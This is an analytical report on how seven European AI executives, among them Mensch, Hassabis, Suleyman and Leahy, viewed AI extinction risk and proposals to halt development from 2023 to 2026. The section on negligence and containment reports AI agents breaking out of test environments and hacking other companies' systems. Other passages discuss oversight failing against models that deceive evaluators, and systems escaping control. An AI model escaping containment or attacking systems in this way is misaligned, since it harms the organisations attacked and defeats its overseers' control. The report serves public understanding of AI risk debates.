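# European AI executives' positions on existential risk, 2023 to 2025

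## The people compared and the statements they signed

Between 2023 and 2025, the heads of Europe's AI companies disagreed in public about whether advanced AI could cause human extinction and whether anyone should halt its development. They were disputing existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm that humanity would survive, such as an AI-assisted pandemic. Someone can worry a great deal about such a pandemic and still regard extinction by AI as science fiction.

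The dispute became public soon after the American company OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model, in March 2023. Within eight months, three open statements had appeared and the British government had held a summit on the subject at Bletchley Park. France hosted another in Paris in February 2025, and a fourth statement followed that October. The statements are useful for comparison because, unlike people giving interviews, all the signatories of a statement agreed to the same wording.

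### The seven leaders

Arthur Mensch co-founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023 and is its chief executive. Mistral builds language models, many of them open-weight, meaning that it publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run and alter them. Jonas Andrulis founded Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg in 2019 and still headed it at the time of both summits. Aleph Alpha sells generative AI to businesses and governments. According to Silicon Republic's *Aleph Alpha, Europe’s answer to OpenAI, just raised half a billion* (2023), it wanted to be the best option for customers whose "sovereignty is at risk". In this debate, sovereignty means a European state's or company's ability to build and run AI without depending on American or Chinese suppliers.

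Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Hassabis is chief executive of what is now Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, and Legg is its chief AGI scientist. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Suleyman left Google in 2022 to run Inflection AI, a Californian chatbot company, and moved to Microsoft in March 2024 to lead its consumer AI division.

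The other two ran smaller London companies. Emad Mostaque founded Stability AI and led it until March 2024. The company helped create Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator. Connor Leahy co-founded Conjecture in 2022 and ran it throughout the period. Conjecture works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend.

Two of these cases are borderline. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American owner, and Suleyman is British but has run only American companies since 2022. Leaving them out would make the comparison tidier but much less informative. Google DeepMind was the only company run from Europe that trained frontier models (general-purpose models at or beyond the most capable level of their time) throughout the period, so without it nobody in the group would have had much frontier training to stop. Executives with no stake in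 sovereignty are also needed to test whether sovereignty politics explains why some European executives play down extinction. Suleyman is a weaker guide to European opinion than the others, but his case is a good check on whether executives' views change when they change employer.

### Two questions and four positions

Ranking the seven on one scale, from most to least alarmed, would conflate two questions. The factual question is whether extinction from AI, or a permanent loss of human control, is a credible risk. The practical question is whether the development of frontier models should stop. A person can think the danger is real and still oppose a halt, either because it would be unenforceable or because a careful developer ought to build such models before a careless one does.

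A leader who answers yes to both questions supports a halt. One who finds the risk credible but wants development to continue holds a position that can be called acceptance. Leaders who are unmoved by the extinction argument fall into two groups, and the difference matters for Europe. Those in the first group claim that the risk is not credible, which is rejection. Those in the second practice redirection, claiming that other risks deserve the attention, which they can do without deciding whether extinction is possible.

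A person could also consistently hold that extinction from AI is not a credible risk but that frontier development should stop for other reasons, such as lost jobs or propaganda. None of the seven argued for this position, though the first statement left room for people who hold it.

### The terms of each statement

The first statement is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the "pause letter", dated 22 March 2023. It was issued by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The institute called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited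 by outside experts, that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Signatories also endorsed a longer programme, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI and public money for safety research.

The word "extinction" does not appear in the body of the letter. Its case for stopping is based on a series of questions about propaganda, job automation, nonhuman minds that might "replace us" and "loss of control of our civilization". The last two come very close to existential risk, but someone worried only about propaganda could sign in good conscience.

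Nine days later, the Future of Life Institute stressed in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its demand was narrow. AI research in general could continue, existing products could stay on the market, and the pause concerned "a very small pool of actors". The institute proposed the amount of computation used to train a system as a workable measure of its power, but did not name a threshold.

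Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that Mostaque and Leahy were among the first 1,100 or so signatories. Mostaque's Stability AI was best known for its image generator, and Leahy's Conjecture was a young safety company, so both men were asking Google, OpenAI and a few others to stop, with little immediate effect on their own firms. If Hassabis had signed, he would have had to halt his own company's main line of work. Mensch could not have signed as head of Mistral because the company did not exist when the letter came out.

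The extinction statement was published on 30 May 2023. In a single sentence of 22 words, signatories agree that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They do not commit themselves to a probability, a date, a law or a halt. The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit behind the statement, kept it short deliberately. It explains in *Statement on AI Risk* that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. In a later newsletter, the Center said its statement was meant to establish a consensus about risk, while the pause letter called for a specific policy on a clear timetable.

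This made the sentence much easier for frontier developers to sign. Fortune (2023) observed that many leading figures who had not signed the March letter signed this statement, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman had complained that the March letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

Five of the seven leaders signed. Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman (then at Inflection) and Mostaque appear near the top of the centre's list. Leahy is much further down, next to two Conjecture colleagues, and The Decoder's *Existential risk* also named him as a signatory on the day of publication. Mensch and Andrulis are not among the several hundred people listed before the "Show More" button. Some leaders of European companies outside Britain did sign, including Peter Sarlin, who headed the Finnish company Silo AI, and Torsten Reil, co-chief executive of the German defence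 company Helsing.

In autumn 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. It borrows the phrase "global priority" and applies it to openness, transparency and broad access. Signatories agree that open models "come with risks and vulnerabilities", that proprietary models do too, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They also reject as naive, or worse, the idea that "tight and proprietary control" is the only protection against society-wide harm. The statement mentions neither extinction nor a halt to AI development. It acknowledges that its signatories differ even on how developers should manage and release open-source AI.

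Mensch's name is seventh on the list. Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, and Charles Gorintin also signed under Mistral's name. Other signatories included Jean-Noël Barrot, then France's digital minister, and Anne Bouverot, who later organised the Paris summit for the French president. Mozilla shows only 82 of the 1,821 signatories, and Andrulis is not among those shown.

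The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, is shorter than the institute's earlier text and makes a stronger demand. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development will proceed "safely and controllably". Writing for the institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) uses a slightly lower threshold, AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks.

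It is debatable whether this amounts to a halt. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, told the institute that it was not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That is hard to reconcile with the word "prohibition" and the lack of an end date. But Russell has a point about scope. The pause letter would have stopped the next round of training runs in 2023. The 2025 text concerns systems that did not exist when people signed it, and a company could have kept training frontier models for some time without breaching it.

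Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, described a coalition of scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders. Mostaque is the only confirmed signatory among the seven leaders. The Future of Life Institute singled him out among AI company executives in its newsletter, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Google's leadership was absent at the launch, according to a newsletter item reproduced in Stephen's Lighthouse's *Open letter demands halt to superintelligence development*. This evidence is second-hand, but it would have been startling news if Hassabis had signed.

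| Leader | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Openness statement (autumn 2023) | Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arthur Mensch | – | – | Signed | – |
| Jonas Andrulis | – | – | – | – |
| Demis Hassabis | – | Signed | – | – |
| Shane Legg | – | Signed | – | – |
| Mustafa Suleyman | – | Signed | – | – |
| Emad Mostaque | Signed | Signed | – | Signed |
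| Connor Leahy | Signed | Signed | – | – |

A dash means that no signature was confirmed, not that the person refused to sign. The lists run to thousands of names, and their hosts display only some of them. The table therefore doesn't show whether Andrulis, who has no confirmed signatures, signed any of the statements. Leahy's dash in the last column probably doesn't indicate disagreement, since he signed both of the 2023 warnings.

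### What a signature can show

The Center for AI Safety verified the signatories of its extinction statement by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Someone shared the pause letter on social media before the embargo lifted, and the Future of Life Institute admitted that people had "incorrectly and maliciously" added names to the list. The institute then tightened its procedure. It now checks every signature by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has staff review the entries. It labels as "verified" only people it has contacted directly or who have declared their support in public.

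Mostaque's and Leahy's signatures are both reliable, because Mostaque defended the pause to the press as a signatory and Leahy later campaigned for a halt. Fortune's report alone would leave some doubt, since it named them two days before the institute admitted the false entries.

Someone who really signed a statement may still have agreed with only part of it. The institute's staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with outside experts such as Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and the other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. The institute conceded that not all of them agreed with it "a hundred percent".

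The security expert Bruce Schneier and Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, signed both the extinction statement and the openness statement. Mensch's signature on the openness statement therefore shows that he thinks open models make AI safer, but not that he rejects extinction risk. Evidence for that has to come from his own remarks.

The same caution applies to *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), a letter that European business leaders sent to the EU institutions in June 2023. They warned that the draft AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty, and argued that very little was yet known about the actual risks of generative AI. They also wrote that regulators should obviously consider safety tests before the release of new models. Mensch signed with his two co-founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix. O and Gorintin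 also signed, and Gorintin gave his affiliation as the French company Alan. Karim Beguir, chief executive of the AI company InstaDeep, signed both this letter and the extinction statement, so opposition to the draft law did not imply indifference to extinction.

Andrulis, the head of Germany's best-known language-model company, is not on the June letter. His absence is more significant than the dashes in the table because the letter's list of signatories is printed in full. It includes the heads of Siemens, Deutsche Telekom and the German AI Association.

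Mostaque's position is the hardest to interpret because he signed a call to stop in March 2023 and, ten weeks later, the extinction statement, which calls for no particular action. The second signature does not show that he retreated from supporting a halt to merely acknowledging the risk, since someone who wants a halt can sign the extinction statement without giving anything up. His signature of October 2025, a year and a half after he left Stability AI, also counts against a retreat.

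Mostaque's business is a better reason for doubt. Stability AI continued to publish models while he ran it. This was consistent with the pause letter because none of the models came near GPT-4, so signing the letter doesn't show how much he would have given up for a halt. He and Leahy have the same record on the 2023 statements, although Mostaque's company gave its models away and Leahy's set out to make AI controllable.

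## Leaders who reject the extinction argument or put other risks first

Arthur Mensch signed neither of the 2023 warnings, so the best evidence for his view of extinction is what he told interviewers. Between October 2023 and September 2026 he argued that application makers are responsible for safety, that AGI is a religious idea, that warnings of extreme risk serve the companies that issue them, and that concentrated power and lost skills are worse dangers. These claims are independent of one another. He seldom addressed whether AI could wipe people out, and much of his case doesn't depend on the answer.

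### Models as programming languages

At a conference in October 2023, Mensch described Mistral's models as a tool, "almost as a programming language", according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He said people can write malware in a programming language, and he placed responsibility for safe distribution on "the application maker". The following month he used the same comparison to criticise the EU's draft AI Act. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2023) reproduced, Mensch argued that lawmakers respond to malware by banning it and strengthening networks, not by regulating the language C. He saw language models as a more abstract way of programming a computer and thought nothing in their behaviour called for different rules.

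The argument is that a general-purpose model has no particular use until someone builds a product with it, and harm comes from particular uses, so whoever picks the use is best placed to prevent the harm and should answer for it. This argument has considerable merit. A company that puts a model into a homework app for children knows far more than Mistral about what could go wrong there, and can test for it.

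Mistral had released its first model, Mistral 7B, only days before the conference, without any moderation. Users found that it would give detailed instructions for making a bomb, which Meta's Llama, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard all refused to provide. "It was not a mistake," Mensch told the audience. He thought the safest design was a model that could answer anything, which developers would then instruct about what to refuse. He did accept that companies like his had a duty to give developers the tools for adding such guardrails.

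Anyone, including a bomb-maker, can download the weights and type in a question without using someone else's application. The user and the application maker are then the same person, so Mensch's scheme leaves safety to someone certain to neglect it. The comparison with C also fails, because a compiler contains no knowledge of chemistry. Someone who writes malware in C has to supply the knowledge, whereas Mistral 7B supplied it to the user.

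Mensch could have made a better defence. Bomb instructions were already online, and anyone who has a model's weights can train the refusals out of it, so moderation would have stopped only the least determined users. That is fair for this release, but it weakens the general argument. If safeguards don't survive publication, the last effective control on a model with really dangerous knowledge is the developer's decision whether to publish it.

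Mensch later applied the same principle to armies. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said of defence customers in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). Defence then brought in 10 to 15 percent of Mistral's revenue. But according to Constantin's *A cover for the negligence* (2026), Mistral was by then also building custom AI tools for individual companies. That makes it close to an application maker, so by Mensch's own 2023 standard it takes on an application maker's responsibility.

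None of this directly addresses extinction. The argument that AI is a tool assumes that harm begins with someone's choice about how to use it. People who fear a loss of control reject that assumption because they think a capable system pursuing a goal could do damage that no user, application maker or developer wanted. Mensch's comparison with the programming language C leaves out this possibility, so it can't rebut their concern.

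### AGI as a religious idea

In April 2024 Mensch told the New York Times that "the whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God". He added that he was a strong atheist and so didn't believe in AGI. In *Mistral boss says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI outsmarting humans*, Hogg (2025) took this to mean that Mensch doubted AGI would ever become a reality.

Taken literally, Mensch's argument requires AGI to be godlike, but by definition AGI would only match people. The remark fits superintelligence better, and it works best as a comment on how Silicon Valley executives talk. In the same interview, Mensch predicted that workers would need to retrain within about two years, so he was not sceptical about AI's near-term effects.

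He had softened his position by January 2026. On a podcast quoted by Global Advisors, he called AGI "a north star", meaning the aim of improving a system over time, though he still thought no single abstraction could solve a company's problems. This view is more defensible, but it gives even less reason to dismiss extinction, since people worry about precisely those systems that keep improving.

Extinction risk depends less on AGI than Mensch's remark implies. To escape human control, a system would have to beat people at particular tasks, such as finding security holes, planning, persuading and improving AI. It could be very bad at many other cognitive tasks, and so fall short of AGI. Misuse would require even less, since a model with no general intelligence could contribute to a catastrophe, though probably not to extinction, if it knew enough biology to help someone engineer a pathogen.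 Someone who does not believe in AGI can rule out scenarios in which AI outclasses people at everything, but that is reassuring only if progress stops well short of that point. Mensch was not planning for it to stop. In September 2026 he said that the American labs' lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next generation would close much of the gap.

Mensch himself gave some of the best evidence of what models could do by then. Testifying to a French commission of inquiry about Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic, he said that modern models can orchestrate attacks, detect vulnerabilities and suggest exploits (The Decoder, *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*). He added that Mistral's models or Chinese ones could find the same vulnerabilities. This testimony is hard to reconcile with his 2023 claim that nothing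 in the behaviour of these models justified new rules.

That June, the French AI safety centre CeSIA reported in *La dernière invention ?* (2026) that AI had near-perfect scores on almost every test designed in 2023 and 2024, and that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code. CeSIA also expected limited computing power to keep slowing progress, and thought new research ideas might become harder to find. The results counted against Mensch's position even if AI could not match people at everything. He had some justification for calling AGI an article of faith in April 2024, but by late 2026 the argument was about how many human abilities AI had yet to match, which people can measure.

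### Who gains from the warnings

Others had claimed before Mensch that talk of extinction serves the companies that engage in it. On 29 October 2023, three days before the Bletchley summit, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of "massive corporate lobbying". In a post that DailyAI reproduced, he said they were attempting "regulatory capture", or seeking rules that would suit them and shut out competitors. He feared that regulation would destroy open-source AI and leave a few American and Chinese companies in control of what people see online. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reported that Andrew Ng, formerly of Google Brain, had also accused Big Tech of exaggerating the risk.

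Hassabis denied that DeepMind was trying to achieve regulatory capture, in a CNBC interview carried by NBC Chicago. His denial doesn't settle much, since a lobbyist would have said the same thing and DeepMind was advising the British government closely in the run-up to the summit. LeCun's own post contains a better answer to the accusation, because he accused Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field who shared the fear of extinction, only of "giving ammunition" to the lobbyists. So even by his account, some people raising the alarm were not doing it for a company.

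LeCun also separated the question of whether the warning was true from the motives behind it. According to The Decoder, he considered the doomsday scenarios "preposterous" and said he had made many arguments to that effect. Those arguments are about AI, so their merit doesn't depend on whether anyone is lobbying.

Mensch dismissed warnings about the dangers of advanced AI as "mostly distraction tactics" when Le Monde and the radio station France Inter asked him about them on 20 February 2026. At the New Delhi AI summit that month, Altman had floated the idea of an international agency for AI, modeled on the one for atomic energy. Amodei had recently published an essay on the dangers of advanced AI, including biological weapons. Mensch said in *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence* that the extreme risks were "still science fiction". His dismissal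 depends on that claim, but he supported it by saying that the people talking about extreme risks also owned the tools that could sway voters, which is a reason to suspect them but not to think they are wrong.

In June, according to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), he also denounced his American competitors' "marketing of fear" and described OpenAI's and Anthropic's calls for regulation as an attempt to stop others catching up. CeSIA responded to the phrase that month, conceding that AI companies have an obvious interest in seeming close to AI that can improve itself, because they would lose part of their value if investors doubted it. But it said researchers disagree mainly about how soon such AI could arrive, and most regard it as at least plausible.

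Mensch's explanation for the alarm covers only some of the people raising it. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drew on more than 100 independent experts, who had full discretion over the content. In a passage that CeSIA quoted, they warned that decades' worth of expected progress could arrive within a few years if each advance in AI made the next one easier. The warning falls well short of forecasting extinction, but no company wrote it to sell a model. Bengio put it more bluntly that November, in CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*. He did not respond to Mensch by name in either place.

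Mensch also has a self-interest in the debate. Hogg suggested that Mensch's wish for light regulation in Europe might explain some of his dismissiveness. In July 2026 Mensch warned businesses that closed AI providers keep their customers' data and compete with them, and Stan (2026) observed in *Mistral CEO* that the pitch ended "at Mistral's door". Mistral sells an alternative to the American labs, so it gains when customers think those labs' fears are for show. If everyone's testimony is discounted for self-interest, Mensch's must be too, and the question of extinction remains unresolved.

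### Negligence and containment

On 29 September 2026, Mensch told CNBC that the American debate about safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors", Constantin reported.

Several AI safety incidents had come to light before Mensch spoke. In July OpenAI admitted that its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a secure test environment and attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge* (Millar, 2026) lists this alongside Google's disclosure in September that Gemini had hacked three companies. Anthropic had described three cases in which Claude models got into organisations' real systems during a test. Amodei then urged the labs to slow down, and the day before Mensch spoke, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not meet the company's safety standards.

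Warning of negligence is hard to reconcile with dismissing the danger as science fiction, because people can only be negligent with something that can cause harm. Mensch went on to say that agents with a lot of tools "can go and do things that you do not expect", and that companies need systems to contain them. This was a concession, because he had compared models to a programming language, and a program in C may surprise its author but doesn't search for new ways to complete its task. The concession was limited, however, because his answer was that Mistral gives its business customers systems to monitor their agents, and he had already accepted much the same duty to supply safety tools in 2023.

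Mensch and the people he criticises disagree about why containment failed. If the labs were careless, a careful company can keep building. Mensch intended to do that, and Mistral had no plans to slow the development of its advanced models. But if containment becomes harder as systems become more capable, care will eventually not be enough. Similar incidents at three separate developers fit the second explanation a little better, though competition could have made all three careless in the same way. In his remarks, Mensch gave no reason to expect that the monitoring that works on today's agents will work on the "bigger and more powerful models" he was raising money to train.

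### Concentrated power and lost skills

In the February interview, Mensch named "massive influence on how people think and how they vote" as the real risk in the near future. He had already warned of an "information oligopoly" of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, which he thought could be used for thought control. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman’s underrated AI fear*, he had told The Times in 2025 that the biggest risk might be "deskilling", with workers growing lazier as they rely on AI to think.

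Mensch's warning about an oligopoly serves Mistral's commercial interests, because more competitors would ease the problem and Mistral is one. Deskilling is the most disinterested of his warnings, since workers can stop thinking for themselves with Mistral's chatbots as easily as with American ones. The worry about influence also has an advantage over the extinction argument because it doesn't depend on capabilities AI lacks, as millions of people already ask these assistants about politics.

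One objection to this position is that a government can both police election manipulation and test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Mensch could fairly reply that political attention is scarce, and that a minister who devotes a summit to extinction has less of it left for anything else. That is a reason to set priorities, but doing so requires an estimate of how likely extinction is, and calling the risk "science fiction" doesn't provide one.

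The dangers are also connected. More capable AI gives more power to whoever controls it, and if a few companies held that power permanently, most of humanity would have lost control of its future. That comes very close to existential risk as this comparison defines it. Deskilling adds to the danger because people who have stopped thinking for themselves are less able to notice when an AI system goes wrong. Anyone who shares Mensch's two fears therefore has more reason to worry about a loss of human control, and Mensch hasn't explained where he thinks this reasoning fails.

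Mensch had a chance to do so on 8 June 2026, when the French think tank Ifri had scheduled a public dialogue between him and Hinton. A week earlier, Lichtenberg (2026) had reported Hinton's view that AI would soon be much smarter than people, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*. Ifri said in its announcement, *AI and Systemic Risks*, that the discussion would cover infrastructure, the balance of power among nations and the lack of tools for governing AI. No transcript or detailed account of the exchange appears to be public. franceinfo published Mensch's attack on the "marketing of fear" on 10 June, and the accusation of negligence followed in September, so there is no sign that Hinton changed Mensch's mind.

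### Rejection, with redirection alongside it

By 2026, Mensch had rejected the extinction argument. He called scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity "science fiction", a judgement that the risk is not credible. The word "still" leaves him room to change his mind, but he did not use it in September. Believing that agents need limits is consistent with believing that extinction is a fantasy.

His position from 2023 to 2025 is less clear. His 2023 statements about responsibility don't address extinction, his 2025 remark about deskilling shifts attention to a different risk, and only his 2024 dismissal of AGI suggests that he rejected the extinction argument. Someone writing at the time of the Paris summit would have had to infer his view. The February 2026 interview makes that inference much safer, because nothing he had said earlier suggests that he once took the risk seriously and later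 changed his mind. He seems to have rejected the argument all along while mostly talking about other things.

### Jonas Andrulis

Too little is known about Andrulis's views to say where he stands on existential risk. No clear statement by him on the pause letter, AGI or a loss of human control has been found. Mensch's views are not a reliable guide to his, although their companies made customers a similar offer. Of the two, only Mensch signed the June 2023 letter against the draft AI Act, so they can't be assumed to agree even about regulation.

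His silence does not show what he thought. He may have found the idea of extinction absurd, or worried about it but seen no reason to raise it with customers. He may also have discussed it at length somewhere that attracted little notice. Of the seven leaders, then, Mensch is the only founder selling European independence who is on record dismissing the risk of extinction.

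## Leaders who accept the risk: continued development or a halt

Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Mostaque and Leahy all signed the extinction statement, and all five have warned elsewhere that people might fail to control advanced AI, a premise Mensch dismisses as science fiction. They disagree about what to do. Hassabis and Legg want careful developers to keep building, Suleyman wants to build narrower systems, Mostaque has backed a halt, with reservations, and Leahy thinks states should make superintelligence illegal.

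### Hassabis and Legg: build carefully, under supervision

Hassabis would have liked the extinction statement to include a sentence about AI's benefits. He signed anyway because he thought credible people should oppose the idea that there was no risk. He has not put a number on the danger, saying only that it is "nonzero" and that he suspects it is significant. At the time of the Bletchley summit he said he was not in the "pessimistic" camp, according to Milmo's *Hope or horror?* (2023). He expects AI to go well if developers have time to do the work properly.

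A week before the summit, Milmo (2023), in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, reported Hassabis's warning that the world had to act immediately on dangers such as AI-aided bioweapons. Hassabis did not think existing systems were dangerous, but he said the next few generations might be once they had "extra capabilities like planning and memory" (quoted in Slashdot, *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, 2023). He wanted governments to start with a body like the IPCC, the UN panel that assesses climate science, and then add a safety research counterpart to CERN, the physics laboratory. Eventually there might be an equivalent of the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, which "actually audits these things" (quoted in OODA Loop).

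This sequence looks slow for the danger he described. Governments founded the IPCC in 1988 but did not agree on binding emissions cuts until 1997. If the next few generations of AI might be dangerous, inspections would have to begin in much less than nine years.

Hassabis had refused to sign the pause letter. He argued that only the signatories would have stopped, whereas for a pause to work, the whole world, including China, would have to take part and someone would have to monitor it. He also thought a long pause could make things worse, because chips and data centres would keep improving. After a ten-year moratorium, a gifted programmer might have the computing power of a data centre at home. For now there are only a few leading developers and they know one another, which he considered a reason for hope.

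Hassabis's case for continuing development starts from the claim that someone will build these systems whatever a careful company does. He used this claim against LeCun, who was confident that developers would find a safe design. Even if LeCun built AI correctly, Hassabis asked, what would stop half the world from building it the wrong way? The same question applies to Google DeepMind, because a careful developer that builds these systems first still needs a way to restrain the others. Hassabis's position therefore depends heavily on the international bodies he wants.

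Legg and his Google DeepMind colleagues made the technical part of the case for continued development in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025). They assumed that AI would improve fairly smoothly as computing power and research effort grew, without large sudden jumps. If so, researchers can test oversight methods on each generation of models and fix what fails before the next one arrives. They need frontier models for this because weaker models may not yet show the behaviour that the safeguards must catch, such as deceiving an evaluator. The approach is reasonable if the assumption holds, but if it doesn't, the first serious failure could come from a system too capable for anyone to correct.

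Both men think AGI may be only years away. A few days before the Bletchley summit, Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he had put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. Hassabis said in Paris on 9 February 2025, the day before the summit there opened, that AGI was perhaps five years away and that society needed to prepare. At Davos in January 2026, a moderator reminded him that he had given a 50 percent chance of AI with all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He replied that he was "still on the same timeline", according to the transcript in A Letter a Day.

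Hassabis also said at Davos that a "slightly slower pace" might be good. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported that in another session he answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined. That answer is consistent with his 2023 complaint that the rest of the world would not join. But his argument about the programmer in the garage also counts against a universal pause that lasts long enough. Either he had come to give that argument less weight, or he had a shorter pause in mind.

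By July 2026, Hassabis was proposing a US-led standards body modelled on the organisation that polices American stockbrokers (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). It would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. AI companies would pay for it and technical experts would staff it, under US government oversight, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026). The body would have far more power than the scientific panel he had wanted governments to start with in 2023, but its reach would be narrower. It could restrain Google and its American rivals, but not the Chinese developers whose absence had been one of his reasons for rejecting the pause letter.

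### Suleyman: containment, then a narrower superintelligence

Suleyman published *The Coming Wave* in September 2023, while running Inflection. The book is about containment, by which he meant the ability to monitor, limit and if necessary shut down a technology. He saw little reason in history to expect containment to work, because useful technologies spread, but he thought people had to make it work anyway. His proposals included a large programme of safety research, audits, treaties and restricting chip supply to buy time. He and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, also called for an international body like the IPCC, as International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis* reported. At Bletchley he told reporters that he didn't rule out a pause and that the question would need serious thought within about five years. He saw no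 evidence that models of GPT-4's size could do catastrophic harm.

When Suleyman moved to Microsoft in March 2024, the company's deal with OpenAI clearly limited what he could do, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025) in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*. Microsoft could not pursue AGI on its own until the two companies revised the deal in October 2025. On 6 November, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team that he would lead.

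Suleyman (2025) launched the product team with an essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*. He wrote that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met could say reassuringly how to guarantee the safety of a system designed to keep getting smarter than people. Because such a system could go on improving itself, people would have to contain it "constantly, in perpetuity", and every lab, start-up and government would have to take part. He proposed instead to build superintelligent systems for particular domains such as medicine, with real restrictions on their autonomy. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

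Suleyman's argument depends on the systems being narrow, but his own examples are not very narrow. He points to MAI-DxO, which solved 85 percent of the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s difficult diagnostic cases, compared with about 20 percent for human doctors. But MAI-DxO coordinates general-purpose language models, which someone still has to build. He also promises everyone an AI companion that will help them learn, work and feel supported, which covers more than one domain.

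Suleyman admitted that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster than his, and called this a collective action problem. In December 2025 he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that might escape its control. That goes further than Hassabis's support for a pause, which depends on everyone else joining, although Microsoft would decide for itself when a system posed that risk. Changing employers seems to have altered what Suleyman could build much more than what he believed about the danger. In 2023 he had doubted that anyone could contain AI, and two years later he still had no solution.

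### Mostaque: a signatory with doubts about the pause

Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, signed the pause letter even though his company releases model weights, which nobody can recall once they are public. He did not endorse the letter in full. Soon after it appeared, he wrote on Twitter that a six-month pause was not the best idea and that he disagreed with parts of the text. He hoped it would start a discussion that brought transparency and governance to an opaque field. That hope fits his practice of publishing models and his belief that the danger lies with companies training much larger ones in secret.

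He did take the danger seriously. In May 2023 he told the BBC that, in the worst case, AI would proliferate and control humanity. He gave a probability only after leaving Stability AI. In a December 2024 post on X, he put the chance that AI systems would wipe people out at 50 percent over an undefined period, calling it a coin toss. Because the estimate has no time limit, it gives little indication of the risk over the next decade and can't be compared with Legg's 2011 range, which covered the year after human-level AI arrived.

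Mostaque resigned in March 2024, saying that more centralised AI would not beat centralised AI, and later founded Intelligent Internet to build open systems. His remedy had changed little, but after doubting the value of a six-month delay in 2023, he signed a call in October 2025 for a prohibition on superintelligence with no end date. By then he no longer answered to Stability AI's investors, but AI had also become far more capable, so his change of job may not explain the shift.

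### Leahy's case for a halt

In 2020 Leahy co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that built and published language models that imitated OpenAI's GPT-3. By 2023 he was calling for a moratorium on frontier training runs.

Leahy argues first that nobody can control systems smarter than people. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs improve, and they can't simply read its goals from those numbers. Training it to be polite shows only that it is polite in the situations they tried. Leahy has compared such training to putting a smiling mask on something alien. He said at the time of the Bletchley summit that if people build systems that surpass humans at politics, business and science, and don't control those systems, "the future belongs to them, not us".

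Suleyman concedes most of this premise in his essay, and Hassabis has said that nobody yet knows the safe way to build such systems. If the problem is only unsolved so far, the premise supports a halt until someone solves it. Justifying a permanent ban would require showing that nobody ever could. Leahy founded a company to work on the problem, so the case for a temporary halt fits him better.

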